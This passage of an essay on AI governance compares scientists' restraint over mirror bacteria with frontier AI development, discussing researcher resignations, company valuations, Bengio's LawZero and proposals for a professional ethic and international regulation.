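The list of signatories gives less guidance on what the company should do instead. In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) points out that the list includes both Nobel laureates and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, also signed. These signatories distrust Anthropic for different reasons, and some run their own AI companies.

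Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about Coxon's charges, but it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei gave a fuller defence in his November essay, which claims that careful developers can make the risks very small. If he is right, safety researchers should stay, because their work is what reduces the risks. Hubinger, however, says the company has no plan for superintelligence. If so, the case for staying depends on finding one before a rival forces the company to move faster.

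Bengio also has an interest here. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter is partly a recruitment appeal. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. This strengthens his case in one respect, because it gives people who leave somewhere else to do the work. But a researcher who studies the faults of the most advanced models would still lose access to them, unless outside evaluators get enough access.

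### Why AI researchers have found restraint harder

Like the mirror biologists Adamala and Glass, Bengio says he failed to see, or avoided seeing, where his own work might lead. But the biologists changed their minds while the dangerous organism was still far from being built, and nearly everyone able to build it then agreed not to. Bengio changed his mind only after ChatGPT's release, when companies already had products to sell, and the field continued the work without him.

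| | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and investment | Research grants, no product | Companies valued at a trillion dollars or more | Mostly law |
| Benefits already in use | None | Models that people rely on every day | Nothing, so a halt has to spare them |
| Agreed line | A living mirror cell, with disputes about earlier steps | None | An ethic first, then law |
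| Rivals | Nothing to gain by being first | Months behind, with much to gain | Law and treaties |

Money is the most obvious difference. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic might go public at close to $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Many employees own shares, so a researcher who argues for a halt may be arguing against their own financial interests and their colleagues'. An ethic can persuade some people to turn the money down, as Coxon's resignation suggests, but it can't persuade everybody, and a company needs only enough people who will accept it. Governments can change the incentive, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause or by refusing a licence to those who cannot show that a system is safe.

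Money doesn't explain everything. Bengio writes that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and Rotblat found much the same at Los Alamos. An ethic can help counter this kind of self-deception. Esvelt, worried about mirror bacteria, asked Relman to find the mistake in his reasoning. AI researchers could likewise, without legislation, make it a normal part of their job to ask outsiders to look for flaws in the case for a project before starting it.

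People already use AI in their work, studies and medical care, so a researcher can point to good it does now, whereas giving up mirror bacteria deprived nobody of anything they had. No ethic or law can remove this difference, but it is an argument for keeping existing models. Whether to train much more powerful ones is a separate decision, and both Hendrycks and the treaty treat it as one.

A professional ethic could help most by giving AI researchers a line they agree not to cross, comparable to the one biologists have against creating a living mirror cell. For example, they could agree that nobody should let a model train its successor unless people understand and approve each change. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a step towards such a rule. With a shared line, engineers would know when to refuse, whistleblowers would know what to report, and legislators would have something definite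 to write into law. The agreement at Asilomar did roughly this for recombinant DNA.

Ethical restraint is weakest among competitors. There was no prize for creating mirror bacteria first, but AI companies believe that the winner will gain a great deal, and each American company thinks, as Bengio puts it, that only it would use the technology morally. Feeling responsible tends to make companies compete harder, since it gives them more reason to want to win. Only governments can remove the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown, bind unwilling companies, and negotiate with China.

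In October 2026, some 400 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Sundaram would warn them that stricter rules alone will not govern science well. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports her view in one respect, because its inspectors would depend on researchers willing to report their own employers.
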